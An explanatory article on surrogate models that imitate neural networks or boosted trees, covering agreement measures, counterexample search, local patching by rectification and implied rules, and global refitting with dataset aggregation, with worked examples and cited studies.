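# Local patching and global refitting when a surrogate model disagrees with the network it imitates

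## Surrogate models, counterexamples and the two ways to correct them

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated one, called the original model. The original is usually a trained neural network, though it can be any predictor too large or complex for a person to follow. The surrogate might be a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer), a list of if-then rules or a short program. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that the purpose is to let a user reason with the surrogate directly instead of querying the original.

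A readable model trained directly on the data is often less accurate than one trained to imitate a network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* compared the options on four datasets in the mid-1990s. On heart-disease records, the networks were 84.5% accurate, and a tree learned from the same records by a standard algorithm was 71.0% accurate. A tree fitted to imitate the network reached 81.8%, keeping most of the network's advantage.

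People also build surrogates because they are easier to compute with or inspect. Suppose a bank wants to know which facts about an applicant were enough to settle a decision. This is quick to work out on a decision tree. On a boosted tree, which adds up the scores of many small trees, finding a smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for converting boosted trees into decision trees. Auditors use surrogates too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could query 32 clinical models but not inspect them wrote surrogates that were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32. Neural networks were the hardest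 to describe.

Training data for a surrogate are easy to get, because the original model supplies the labels. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, uses five lines of Python to train a network, get its predicted class for every training input, and fit a tree of depth at most three to those classes instead of the true ones. The surrogate can also be trained on newly generated inputs, as in TREPAN, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik's paper. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples near the bottom of a tree, since few reach that far. TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to a node, has the network label them, and considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing the next question. It draws each feature from that feature's own distribution, so a generated patient may combine an age and a blood pressure that rarely go together. This kind of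 mismatch between training inputs and the inputs met in use is called skew.

### Agreement, and the distribution behind it

Agreement, or fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same output. Write $f$ for the original model, $g$ for the surrogate and $D$ for a distribution over inputs. Then

$$A_D(g,f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,].$$

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this definition to study attackers who copy a model by querying it. In practice, one measures the fraction of inputs in a finite test set on which the two models agree.

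A surrogate that agrees perfectly with the original repeats all its mistakes, so agreement is a different measure from accuracy. A surrogate can also be right where the original is wrong. On a DNA dataset in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the extracted tree gave the correct class for 87.6% of test examples but matched the network on only 85.7%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which parts of the input mattered.

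The subscript $D$ should be kept because agreement depends on which inputs are tested. Usually we care about typical inputs, those drawn from the distribution on which the surrogate is meant to be used, but high agreement there is little evidence of agreement elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match nested brackets and then compressed part of their internal representations. With as few as four dimensions left, the compressed version made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On unseen patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the compressed version deviated considerably. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than those in training, which is still a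 failure to imitate it. These surrogates were simplified networks rather than trees or rule lists, but agreement depends on the test inputs for those too.

A surrogate has agreement 1 under every distribution only if it matches the original on every input. Queries alone cannot always establish such a match. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks whose output is non-zero on at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the input space, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take and $k$ grows with the network's width. For 8-bit pixels and $k = 3$, that is at most about one input in 16.8 million, and a query must land on one of these inputs to reveal that the network is not zero everywhere. This is a worst case built for a proof, and trained networks may be easier to check. Tree ensembles can be copied exactly with a stronger kind of query. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and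 Vidal (2025) assume an oracle that returns the nearest input with a different output, and they use its results to reconstruct the whole model.

### Capacity

A surrogate with no limit on its size could copy almost anything, and nobody could read it. Capacity is how complex a function the surrogate is allowed to represent. For a tree the limit may be a maximum depth or number of questions, for a rule list a number of rules. Vidal and Ferry write the compromise as

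$$\min_{g}\; L(g,f) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures disagreement with the original, $R$ measures complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement one will accept for a simpler model. A hard cap does the same job more bluntly. TREPAN's trees could have at most 15 questions in these experiments, and agreement with the networks ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

Raising the cap helps only up to a point because, as Audemard and colleagues note, a decision tree exactly equivalent to a boosted tree can need exponentially many nodes. Most surrogates that people can read therefore disagree with the original somewhere. The practical questions are where they disagree and how often inputs fall in those regions.

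### The refinement loop

An input on which the surrogate and the original model disagree, labelled with the original model's output, is a counterexample. Counterexamples drive a simple loop:

1. Fit a surrogate to inputs labelled by the original model.
2. Search for an input on which the two give different outputs.
3. Correct the surrogate using that input and the original's label.
4. Go back to the search, and stop when it finds nothing, when time runs out or when agreement is good enough.

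The search for counterexamples in the second step affects how closely the surrogate matches the network. Random sampling, the obvious method, gets slower as the surrogate improves because the remaining disagreements are rare. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) compared it with a search guided by the network's internal states. The surrogates were finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. For a network that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, random sampling found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, while the guided search found ten. The automaton built with random sampling agreed with the network on 87.12% of the network's training strings, compared with 99.98% for the one built with the guided search.

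A surrogate's task is to reproduce the original model, including its mistakes, so the original's output is the correct label for a counterexample even when that output is wrong. Weiss and colleagues also trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but their search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which is not a valid address. A faithful surrogate should accept that string too. A counterexample is therefore never mislabelled, at least when the original always gives the same output for the same input, and it can't be ignored as probable noise the way an awkward training point often is.

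TREPAN, an early example of tree extraction, queried the network while growing a tree but did not repair a finished one. The repair loop comes from exact learning and from the automatic writing of programs. In exact learning, Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm of 1987, which Weiss and colleagues applied to networks, learns an automaton from a teacher's counterexamples. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues paired a solver that fills the gaps in a partial program with a second solver that checks the result against a specification. They added each input on which the program failed to the list that the next attempt had to handle correctly. A checksum program with 32 input bits, and so more than four billion possible inputs, took 25 rounds. In *Program sketching* (2012), Solar-Lezama calls the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

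In program synthesis, the loop eventually finds a way of filling the gaps that satisfies the specification, or reports failure if none exists. A surrogate of limited capacity normally has no perfect version to find, so every attempt is a compromise. Removing the limit doesn't necessarily solve this. On the email network, 178 seconds of corrections produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the network's training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have represented what that network had learned.

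### Patching and refitting

A small example from Audemard and colleagues shows the two broad ways to correct a surrogate. A boosted tree approves a loan exactly when the applicant earns more than $30,000 and has a permanent job. The surrogate is a decision tree that approves anyone who earns over $30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan, and anyone who earns over $20,000 and has a permanent job. Three salary bands and two yes-or-no facts give twelve kinds of applicant, and the models differ on three of them. If all twelve were equally common, the models would agree on 75% of applicants. For example, the surrogate approves an applicant who earns $25,000, has a permanent job and has repaid a loan, but the boosted tree refuses.

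A local patch changes the surrogate's output only in a chosen region around the counterexample. Here it changes one leaf, the endpoint for people who earn between 20 and 30 and have permanent jobs, from "approve" to "refuse". That leaf also handles applicants who have never repaid a loan, so one patch corrects two of the three disagreements, and agreement rises to 11 in 12. Every applicant who ends at another leaf gets the same answer as before. A patch's scope is the set of inputs whose output it sets, and choosing it needs care. A patch can also add a question instead of changing an answer. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), where a tree imitates a language model, the algorithm keeps a rule short until the language model's output contradicts it, then splits the rule at the first feature on which the new case differs from the old one.

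A global refit adds the counterexample to the training data and fits the whole surrogate again. Any part of the old tree may change, including the first question and the answers for applicants far from the one who prompted the correction. This freedom can improve the surrogate. Given all twelve kinds of applicant with the boosted tree's labels, a standard tree learner would produce a smaller tree with no disagreements and only two questions, first whether the salary is over 30 and then whether the job is permanent. Two patches, followed by removing redundant questions, would produce the same tree. The loan example is an easy case, though, because a very small tree can represent the original exactly.

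### A pocket that one threshold cannot reach

In a harder case, the only input is a number $x$ distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The original model outputs 1 in a small pocket from 0.10 to 0.12 and from 0.5 to 1, and 0 everywhere else. The surrogate has very little capacity. It has a single threshold $t$ and outputs 1 when $x \ge t$ and 0 otherwise.

The best threshold is $t = 0.5$. The surrogate then misses the pocket, which holds 2% of inputs, and agrees with the network on the other 98%. Moving the threshold slightly in either direction still misses the pocket and adds errors near 0.5. Lowering it enough to include any of the pocket makes the surrogate wrong on everything from 0.12 to 0.5, which is 38% of inputs.

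The 98% agreement rate is for inputs drawn uniformly from the full range. The same surrogate agrees 90% of the time on inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, and never inside the pocket. A test on 100 random inputs from the full range has about a 13% chance of missing the pocket, and a test on 20 has about a two in three chance.

Suppose the search finds $x = 0.11$, with the label 1. The label is right, but no single threshold can output 1 at 0.11 and 0 at 0.3. A patch could make an exception for 0.11, but one point doesn't show where the pocket ends. A refit could add the point to the training data, where it would conflict with all the data between 0.12 and 0.5.

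## Local patching: exception rules, added splits and how far a correction reaches

A patch for the counterexample at 0.11 can take several forms. In a rule list, where the first rule whose condition holds gives the output, the patch is an exception placed before the existing rules that outputs 1 if $x$ lies between 0.10 and 0.12. All other inputs still go through the threshold at 0.5. The exception would have no effect at the end of the list, because the earlier rules already cover every input. In a tree, the patch replaces the leaf for inputs below 0.5 with two further splits, one at each end of the pocket. A single split at 0.12 that outputs 1 on the lower side would also change the output for everything from 0 to 0.10, reducing agreement to 90%. The simplest patch is a stored case, a table entry that outputs 1 for exactly 0.11 and leaves all other inputs to the old surrogate.

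A patch's form matters less than how far it reaches. The table compares patches that output 1 on different intervals around the same counterexample.

| Scope of the patch | Agreement, inputs from 0 to 1 | Agreement, inputs from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98% | 90% |
| 0.11 only | 98% | 90% |
| 0.10 to 0.12 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.09 to 0.13 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.05 to 0.17 | 90% | 50% |

All four patches correct the counterexample. The stored case has no measurable effect on agreement because a continuous input almost never equals 0.11 exactly. The widest patch causes more disagreement with the network than the original mistake did.

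The arithmetic is the same for any patch. Let $S$ be the scope, $y$ the output that the patch sets there, $g$ the old surrogate and $g'$ the patched one. Then

$$A_D(g',f)-A_D(g,f)=\Pr_D[x\in S,\ f(x)=y,\ g(x)\neq y]\;-\;\Pr_D[x\in S,\ f(x)\neq y,\ g(x)=f(x)].$$

The first term is the probability that the patch repairs a disagreement, and the second is the probability that it creates one. For the interval from 0.05 to 0.17, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10. A good scope is as large as possible while the original model outputs $y$ everywhere inside it. Finding the edge of that region requires more information from the original model.

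### Rectification

Audemard and colleagues use logic to derive the scope of a correction from the original model. When a decision tree and a boosted tree $f$ disagree on an input $x$, their algorithm computes an abductive explanation of $f(x)$, which is a set of conditions $t$ that $x$ meets and that guarantees the output, so $f(x')=f(x)$ for every input $x'$ that meets $t$. Such an explanation is a stronger claim than saying which features mattered most, because it allows no exceptions.

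In their loan example, the boosted tree consists of two small trees and approves an applicant when the trees' scores add up to more than zero. The counterexample is again the applicant who earns $25,000, has a permanent job and has repaid a loan. For anyone earning $30,000 or less, the first small tree contributes −1 and the second contributes at most +1, so the total can't exceed zero. The condition "salary not above $30,000" is therefore an abductive explanation of the refusal, regardless of the applicant's job or earlier loan.

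The explanation becomes a rule: if the salary is not above $30,000, refuse. The original model implies this rule, in the sense that it gives the rule's output to every input that meets the rule's conditions. Write $G$ for the logical formula that describes the inputs the surrogate approves. Correcting the surrogate then takes one of two forms:

$$G' = G \lor t \quad\text{if the original approves,}\qquad G' = G \land \lnot t \quad\text{if it refuses.}$$

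So the correction either adds the rule's region to the approved inputs or removes it. Both formulas are special cases of rectification, an operation that modifies a classifier to satisfy any formula $F$ about inputs and outputs. If $P_F$ describes the inputs for which $F$ permits only approval, and $N_F$ those for which it permits only refusal, the rectified classifier approves the inputs that satisfy $(G \land \lnot N_F)\lor P_F$. The classifier's output stays the same wherever $F$ does not determine it.

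The result still has to be a decision tree, so the algorithm edits the old one path by path:

1. It skips every path from the root to a leaf whose conditions contradict the rule. This check includes known links between conditions, such as the fact that a salary above $30,000 is also above $20,000.
2. It skips any remaining leaf that already has the rule's output.
3. It replaces each leaf that is left with questions about those conditions of the rule that the path has not yet tested. Inputs that meet them all get the rule's output, and the others keep the old one.
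4. It simplifies the tree from the leaves upwards, dropping a question when the rest of the path already fixes the answer or when both answers lead to identical subtrees.

In the loan tree, these steps produce the one-leaf patch described earlier, on the leaf for permanent employees who earn between $20,000 and $30,000. The path to that leaf already establishes that the salary is not above $30,000, so the algorithm adds no question. Both answers to the job question on that branch now lead to refusal, so the algorithm removes the question. The question about $20,000 then has two identical branches, so the algorithm removes it too, leaving three of the tree's original five questions.

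The rule covers eight of the twelve kinds of applicant. The surrogate already refused six of these, and the patch corrects its disagreement with the network on the other two. No search had found one of these disagreements, which concerns applicants who have never repaid a loan, and a stored case would not have corrected it.

One disagreement remains, over applicants who earn more than $30,000 and have repaid a loan but have no permanent job. Lacking a permanent job is enough for refusal, but bounding the two small trees separately does not show this. Each tree can contribute +1 for some applicant without a permanent job, but the two never do so for the same applicant. Adding the condition "salary above $30,000" lets the separate bounds prove refusal and gives a narrower rule that is still correct. Audemard and colleagues accept narrower rules in exchange for speed. Their "tree-specific explanations"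 take polynomial time to compute but may contain conditions that a slower method would remove.

### Why agreement cannot fall

Proposition 4 of the paper guarantees that, after each correction, the set of inputs on which the tree and the boosted tree disagree is a strict subset of the previous set. The correction leaves the tree's output unchanged outside the rule's scope and makes it equal to the boosted tree's output everywhere within that scope. So no agreement is lost, and the counterexample moves from disagreement to agreement.

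In the formula for the change in agreement, the second term is zero, because $f(x)=y$ throughout $S$. What remains is

$$A_D(g',f)-A_D(g,f)=\Pr_D[x\in S,\ g(x)\neq f(x)]\;\geq\;0.$$

This holds for every distribution $D$, so whoever applies the patch doesn't need to know which inputs are typical, and the counterexamples can come from a search that visits unusual parts of the input space. The gain is never negative, though it is zero if people never use the surrogate on the inputs the patch corrects.

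The guarantee also holds for any starting tree and any valid rule, so the explanation does not have to be the best one. A more general rule repairs more at once, and the choice among valid explanations affects how good the tree is if the process stops early. The order of corrections matters less, because rules implied by the same model never conflict, and applying a fixed set of them in any order gives the same classifier. However, each rule can add splits at many leaves, and in tests on thirteen datasets most of the trees grew considerably.

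The result depends on the original model implying the rule. Suppose someone patched the same loan counterexample with a different rule that also covers it, such as refusing anyone with a permanent job. This rule repairs the same two disagreements, but it also refuses applicants with permanent jobs who earn more than $30,000, whom the boosted tree approves whether or not they have repaid a loan. That creates two new disagreements, so agreement over the twelve kinds of applicant stays at 75%. Agreement would fall on a distribution with many well-paid permanent employees.

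### Implied rules for neural networks

Boosted trees suit this method because their thresholds supply the conditions. The loan model uses only whether a salary exceeds $20,000 and whether it exceeds $30,000, so a condition such as "not above $30,000" covers a whole range. A neural network has no such list of thresholds. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives the usual definition of an explanation for networks, in which some features stay fixed at their exact values and the others vary freely. To compute such an explanation, a program starts with all features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. Each time, a verifier, which can prove statements about a network's outputs, checks whether any permitted input changes the class.

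Exact values are a serious limitation for a patch. The pocket example has only one feature, so the explanation of the output at 0.11 is "$x = 0.11$". The patch is valid but nearly useless, because it applies only at that value. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, note more generally that such explanations mostly describe regions of zero volume. On their network for heart-attack risk, which has 13 input features, the explanations kept about eight features at their exact values on average. Such a rule would hardly ever apply to another patient, at least if several of the eight are continuous measurements.

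Rules for images can have an even narrower scope. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations that hold only within a small distance of the image. For a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, the explanations used 224 of the 784 pixels on average when the method was combined with an earlier verifier-based tool, and 280 when that tool was used alone. Both approaches took about 14 seconds per image. The network's classification is guaranteed to stay the same if those pixels are unchanged and every other pixel changes by at most 0.05. A patch based on such a rule would correct the surrogate on near-copies of one image, so a second badly drawn 7 would need its own patch.

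The same work shows that two features may each be irrelevant when the other is fixed, yet matter when both vary, so checking them separately does not justify dropping both from a rule's premise. *FAME* instead bounds the worst combined effect of a whole group of features. The bounds are loose, which can leave unnecessary pixels in the rule but cannot make it false. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a similar idea, computing explanations on a simplified network built so that whatever suffices for it also suffices for the original. That construction is essential because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, an explanation computed on an ordinary surrogate need not hold for the original model. An ordinary surrogate therefore cannot be used to certify its own patches.

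Labbaf and colleagues derive rules that cover a region of inputs rather than a single point. They translate the network into logic and add two statements, that the input is a particular point and that the output is a class other than the one the network assigns to that point. A solver proves that the combination is contradictory. From the proof, a technique called Craig interpolation extracts a weaker condition on the input that still rules out any other class. Every input that meets this condition therefore gets the same class as the starting point. Labbaf and colleagues call the set of these inputs the impact space, and a patch can use it as its scope. For the pocket, such a condition could be the full interval from 0.10 to 0.12.

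For the heart-attack network, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this took 0.04 seconds per patient and produced rules of about 51 inequalities. Exhaustive simplification cut one version to fewer than four inequalities on average, in about 17 seconds. For a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, the rules took about ten seconds and had 209 inequalities with most of the interpolation methods, but more than 67,000 with the one designed to give the weakest conditions. Exhaustive simplification timed out on that network. The inequalities can also combine features, as in $2x_1 + x_3 \geq 7$, which a tree that splits on one feature at a time can't test directly.

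Depth was another obstacle, because the solver has to consider both states of every neuron that can switch between passing its input on and outputting zero. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the work by fixing selected neurons in the state they have at the starting point and adding to the rule a requirement that they stay in it. The rule remains valid for the full network, though its scope may be smaller. The method handled networks too deep for earlier logical methods, and the networks trained for the experiments had up to 14 layers. They acknowledge that the explanations remain large and complex.

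As of 2026, existing methods can compute rules that a network implies, and for small networks on tabular data these rules may be short enough to insert into a surrogate. For image networks, the rules either have a tiny scope or are too long to be readable. None of these works used its explanations to patch a surrogate, so it is unknown how much such patches would improve agreement with the network.

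### Choosing a scope by queries and stored cases

Without an implied rule, one can still query the original model at inputs near the counterexample. In the pocket example, the network outputs 1 at 0.11 and 0 at 0.05, so repeatedly testing the midpoint finds the lower edge to within 0.0001 in ten queries, and ten more find the upper edge. With many features, the boundary is a surface instead of two points, and it may have holes that queries miss. Queries can still expose a bad guess. If someone proposes a patch that outputs 1 from 0.05 to 0.17, each random query in that interval has a five in six chance of finding that the network outputs 0. If many queries in a row agree with a patch, errors inside its scope are probably rare, but this is weaker than the guarantee of rectification.

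Another approach is to check a proposed exception against earlier cases. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed ripple-down rules around 1990, after experience with maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. Rules in such systems interact, so a change that fixes one case can easily spoil others. Ripple-down rules store each rule with the case that prompted it, called its cornerstone case. When a rule gives a wrong conclusion, the expert attaches an exception to it, which can apply only to inputs the rule already covers. The expert picks the exception's conditions from the features that differ between the new case and the stored case, so the exception changes the conclusion for the new case but not for the stored one. Later versions compare the exception with every stored case it could affect.

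For a surrogate, the original model could replace the expert in supplying the correct output, but it does not pick the conditions, and much of the quality of a ripple-down system comes from experts picking sensible ones. A program could pick the widest exception consistent with the stored cases, but it would need many cases, because the exception could still introduce errors on inputs between them. Suppose the program holds $n$ cases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and widens the exception around 0.11 until it meets a case labelled 0 on each side. The exception overshoots the pocket by about $1/n$ at each end on average. With 100 stored cases, the total overshoot averages 0.02, which cancels the whole benefit of covering the pocket. With 1,000 cases, average agreement is about 99.8%.

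A looser check accepts an exception if it improves the overall score on the stored cases. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to revise safety rules for AI agents, with labels from people instead of an original model. For example, a rule that blocks destructive commands might gain an exception for temporary files. The program scores each candidate edit on all the labelled records and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. An edit can therefore be accepted even if it makes the rules misjudge a record they used to handle correctly, as long as it improves the results on other records by more. In ripple-down rules, the comparison with the cornerstone case is meant to prevent this.

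### Edits that serve another goal

A patch can also pass a strict test that measures something other than agreement and still move the surrogate away from the network it imitates. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, studied this with networks trained to play a small game in which the player must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to examine every one. For each network, a program recorded the network's preferred action in every state, fitted an ordered list of rules to those actions and wrote the list in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

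The program then edited the list by adding a more specific rule at some position, reordering rules or deleting one. It kept an edit only if the return rose by at least a fixed margin. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and the game was small enough for the program to calculate it exactly. No accepted edit can therefore make play worse, and because the return has a maximum, the editing must stop after finitely many steps.

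Garrido-Merchán ran this on 15 fully trained networks and 15 whose training stopped early. For the fully trained networks, the fitted rules already achieved the best possible return of 0.812, and the program accepted no edits. For the networks stopped early, the fitted rules averaged 0.603, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. Editing raised this average to the optimum. Of the 15 rule lists, 14 reached it exactly, none needing more than two edits. The same edits raised average disagreement with the network's preferred actions from 29.2% to 31.5%, weighting each state by how often the network visits it.

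The small rise in disagreement follows from the test. Networks whose training was stopped early reached the goal only about 70% of the time when they always took their preferred action, while the edited rules always reached it. Copying the network more closely would have meant copying some of its failures. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a repaired program, not a faithful clone. The edited rules play the game better, but they mislead anyone reading them to find out what the network does wherever an edit has replaced the network's bad move with a good one.

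Where an edit comes from matters less than the test it must pass. In a further trial on three of the early-stopped networks, the language model Claude read the fitted rules and found an unnecessary condition in the rule for walking to the key, which could leave players without the key stuck beside the door. Claude wrote a version without it, and the lists reached the optimum after one or two edits. The automatic search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations on the same lists.

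The same procedure could work for imitation if it accepted an edit only when exact agreement rose. Agreement would then never decrease under the chosen weighting of states. It could still decrease under another weighting, for instance if players began in different positions, because an accepted edit may create some disagreements while repairing more.

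## Global refitting: training again on the augmented data

Unlike a patch, which has a limited scope, a global refit on the enlarged data can change any part of the surrogate. The refitted surrogate may get outputs wrong that were right before, and it may still get the new point wrong.

This freedom helps when the error comes from a misplaced rule rather than a missing exception. Suppose the original model outputs 1 for inputs of 0.5 and above and 0 below, with no pocket this time, and the training inputs nearest the boundary are 0.40 and 0.52. A standard tree learner puts its threshold midway between them, at 0.46, so the surrogate is wrong on the 4% of inputs between 0.46 and 0.50. The search finds one counterexample, at 0.47. After a refit, the threshold lies midway between 0.47 and 0.52, at 0.495, and disagreement falls to 0.5%. Adding one point has removed seven eighths of the error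 without making the surrogate larger, whereas a stored case would have corrected only the input 0.47.

A refit can also merge rules. Patches accumulate in the order the search finds errors, so a surrogate with many of them may need a dozen exceptions to express what one well-chosen test would. Running the learning algorithm again may find that test.

### How much data to add, and what to keep

Adding one counterexample to thousands of training points barely changes the totals a tree learner uses. Many learners also enforce a minimum leaf size, the smallest number of training points that may share an endpoint of the tree. If the minimum is five, a single counterexample can never have a leaf to itself. Adding copies of the point gets round both obstacles but doesn't show where the disagreement ends, whereas labelling a sample of nearby inputs does. For the pocket between 0.10 and 0.12, inputs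 spaced 0.005 apart around the counterexample would let a deep enough tree place each edge to within 0.0025. Labelling these extra inputs takes more queries and puts more of the training set in a region that few typical inputs fall in.

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sample new training data from across a whole leaf of a decision tree. The tree is a surrogate for a simulator, for example of an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, and predicts how close a run comes to breaking a safety requirement. The algorithm takes the leaves that predict a violation, or come closest to predicting one, and simulates random inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to each leaf. If too few of these runs break the requirement, it adds all of them, including the safe ones, to the data and fits the tree again. The safe runs correct a leaf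 that predicted violations too broadly. With at most one refit allowed, the method found violations in 33 of 37 test problems. This result measures how well the tree guides a search, and a tree can do that while predicting most other runs badly.

Sampling neighbours can bring little improvement for the number of extra labels it needs. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the numbers in a planning problem that would give its best solution some wanted property, such as a clinic in a particular district. A tree learns which changes work. The algorithm fits the tree only once, and before doing so it can draw and label extra points around every working change it has found. On 127 small problems about choosing items, the best version with this step found changes with an average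 size of 74.1, against 76.9 for the best version without it. This improvement of under 4% took about 45% more labels.

One can judge whether a sample is large enough by checking whether repeated samples of that size produce the same split. If samples of 200 points keep producing different splits, for example, 200 points are too few. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines the stability of a split at two levels: how often samples of a given size lead to each feature, and how much the threshold varies once the feature is fixed. As the number of points labelled by the original model grows, the choice converges on a single best split.

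Old training points stay correct because the original model has not changed, but fitting them uses some of a small tree's limited splits. This matters most in control tasks, where an early surrogate can reach situations that a better one never would. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that small trees trained by imitation waste capacity on situations they never reach, and that trees optimised directly for reward did significantly better. Deleting the old points would free some of that capacity, but it could also bring back errors that those points had corrected.

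A tree learner normally starts refitting from an empty tree, whereas a surrogate trained by small numerical adjustments can continue from its previous state. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) continues from the existing surrogate. In each round, its algorithm generates altered inputs meant to change the original models' output, queries those models on the inputs and updates the surrogate on the answers. The tree in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* also never starts again, and changes only when individual rules are deepened or retired. After 200 practice layouts, it had about 30 rules and handled 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts correctly, though that counts the robot's successes rather than agreement with the language model.

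### Dataset aggregation

The standard refitting loop, dataset aggregation (DAgger), comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to deal with compounding errors. For example, a program that copies a driver trains on the road positions the driver reaches. One mistake takes it somewhere the data do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's inputs, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, compared with $T\epsilon$ if errors did not compound.

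The algorithm has five steps:

1. Record the expert at work and fit an imitator to those data.
2. Run the current imitator and record every input it reaches.
3. Label each of those inputs with the expert's answer.
4. Add them to all the earlier data and fit again.
5. Repeat from step 2, then return whichever imitator does best on validation data.

When DAgger is used to train a surrogate, the original model takes the expert's place. DAgger adds every input the surrogate reaches to the training data, including those on which the two models already agree, whereas the counterexample loop adds only inputs on which they disagree.

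In a racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to copy a human's steering, adding about 1,000 inputs per round. After 15 rounds, the controller never fell off the track. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well in advance and the data did not show what to do right next to one. Programs trained with DAgger got stuck too, but this added labelled examples of how to get free, which helped later programs at other obstacles.

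Repeated errors can also clutter the data. Letting the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds raised Mario's average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, the early data held too many inputs recorded while Mario was stuck in one place.

The guarantee compares the imitators with the best one that could have been chosen in hindsight. Let $g_i$ be the surrogate in round $i$, $D_i$ the distribution of inputs it reaches, and $\ell_i(g)$ the average loss of any surrogate $g$ on $D_i$, where the loss penalises disagreement with the original model. A learner has no regret if

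$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(g_i)\;-\;\min_{g}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(g)\;\le\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0.$$

In words, the surrogates do almost as well on average, each on inputs that arrive after its own fit, as the best single surrogate does on all the inputs together. Write $\epsilon_N$ for that best surrogate's average loss, the second term above. The smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average, so

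$$\min_i \ell_i(g_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(g_i)\;\le\;\epsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

Therefore, if some permitted surrogate fits the collected data well, at least one surrogate in the sequence has a low loss on the inputs it reaches itself. Under the conditions below, with unlimited data in each round, $\gamma_N$ falls to the order of $1/T$ after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$.

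The last surrogate may not be the good one, so DAgger keeps them all and picks one at the end. If the surrogate's capacity is tightly limited, $\epsilon_N$ may be large and the guarantee weak.

The no-regret inequality holds however the inputs are chosen, so it also applies when they come from a search for counterexamples. In that case it covers only loss on the inputs the search returned, which may be a poor guide to loss on typical inputs. If the search returns only counterexamples, each surrogate is wrong on its whole batch, so the average loss cannot be small. A no-regret learner's average loss can stay high in the long run only if every permitted surrogate does badly on the collected counterexamples. Otherwise, the search must eventually fail to find any.

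Ross and colleagues require either a bounded loss that is strongly convex in the surrogate's parameters or a learner that has no regret for some other reason. A strongly convex loss is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Adding the hundredth batch to the 99 earlier ones therefore shifts the bottom of the bowl only slightly, so successive surrogates become more and more alike. The racing controller is a linear model fitted with such a loss, squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Refitting on all past data is not essential. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any no-regret method that updates on each new batch, such as gradient descent, has similar guarantees.

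### Why greedy trees fall outside the guarantee

A decision tree's loss is not convex. As a split's threshold moves, the number of errors stays constant between training points and jumps when the threshold passes one, and there is no halfway point between splitting on salary and splitting on employment. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) conclude in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that no tree learner has the guarantees DAgger needs.

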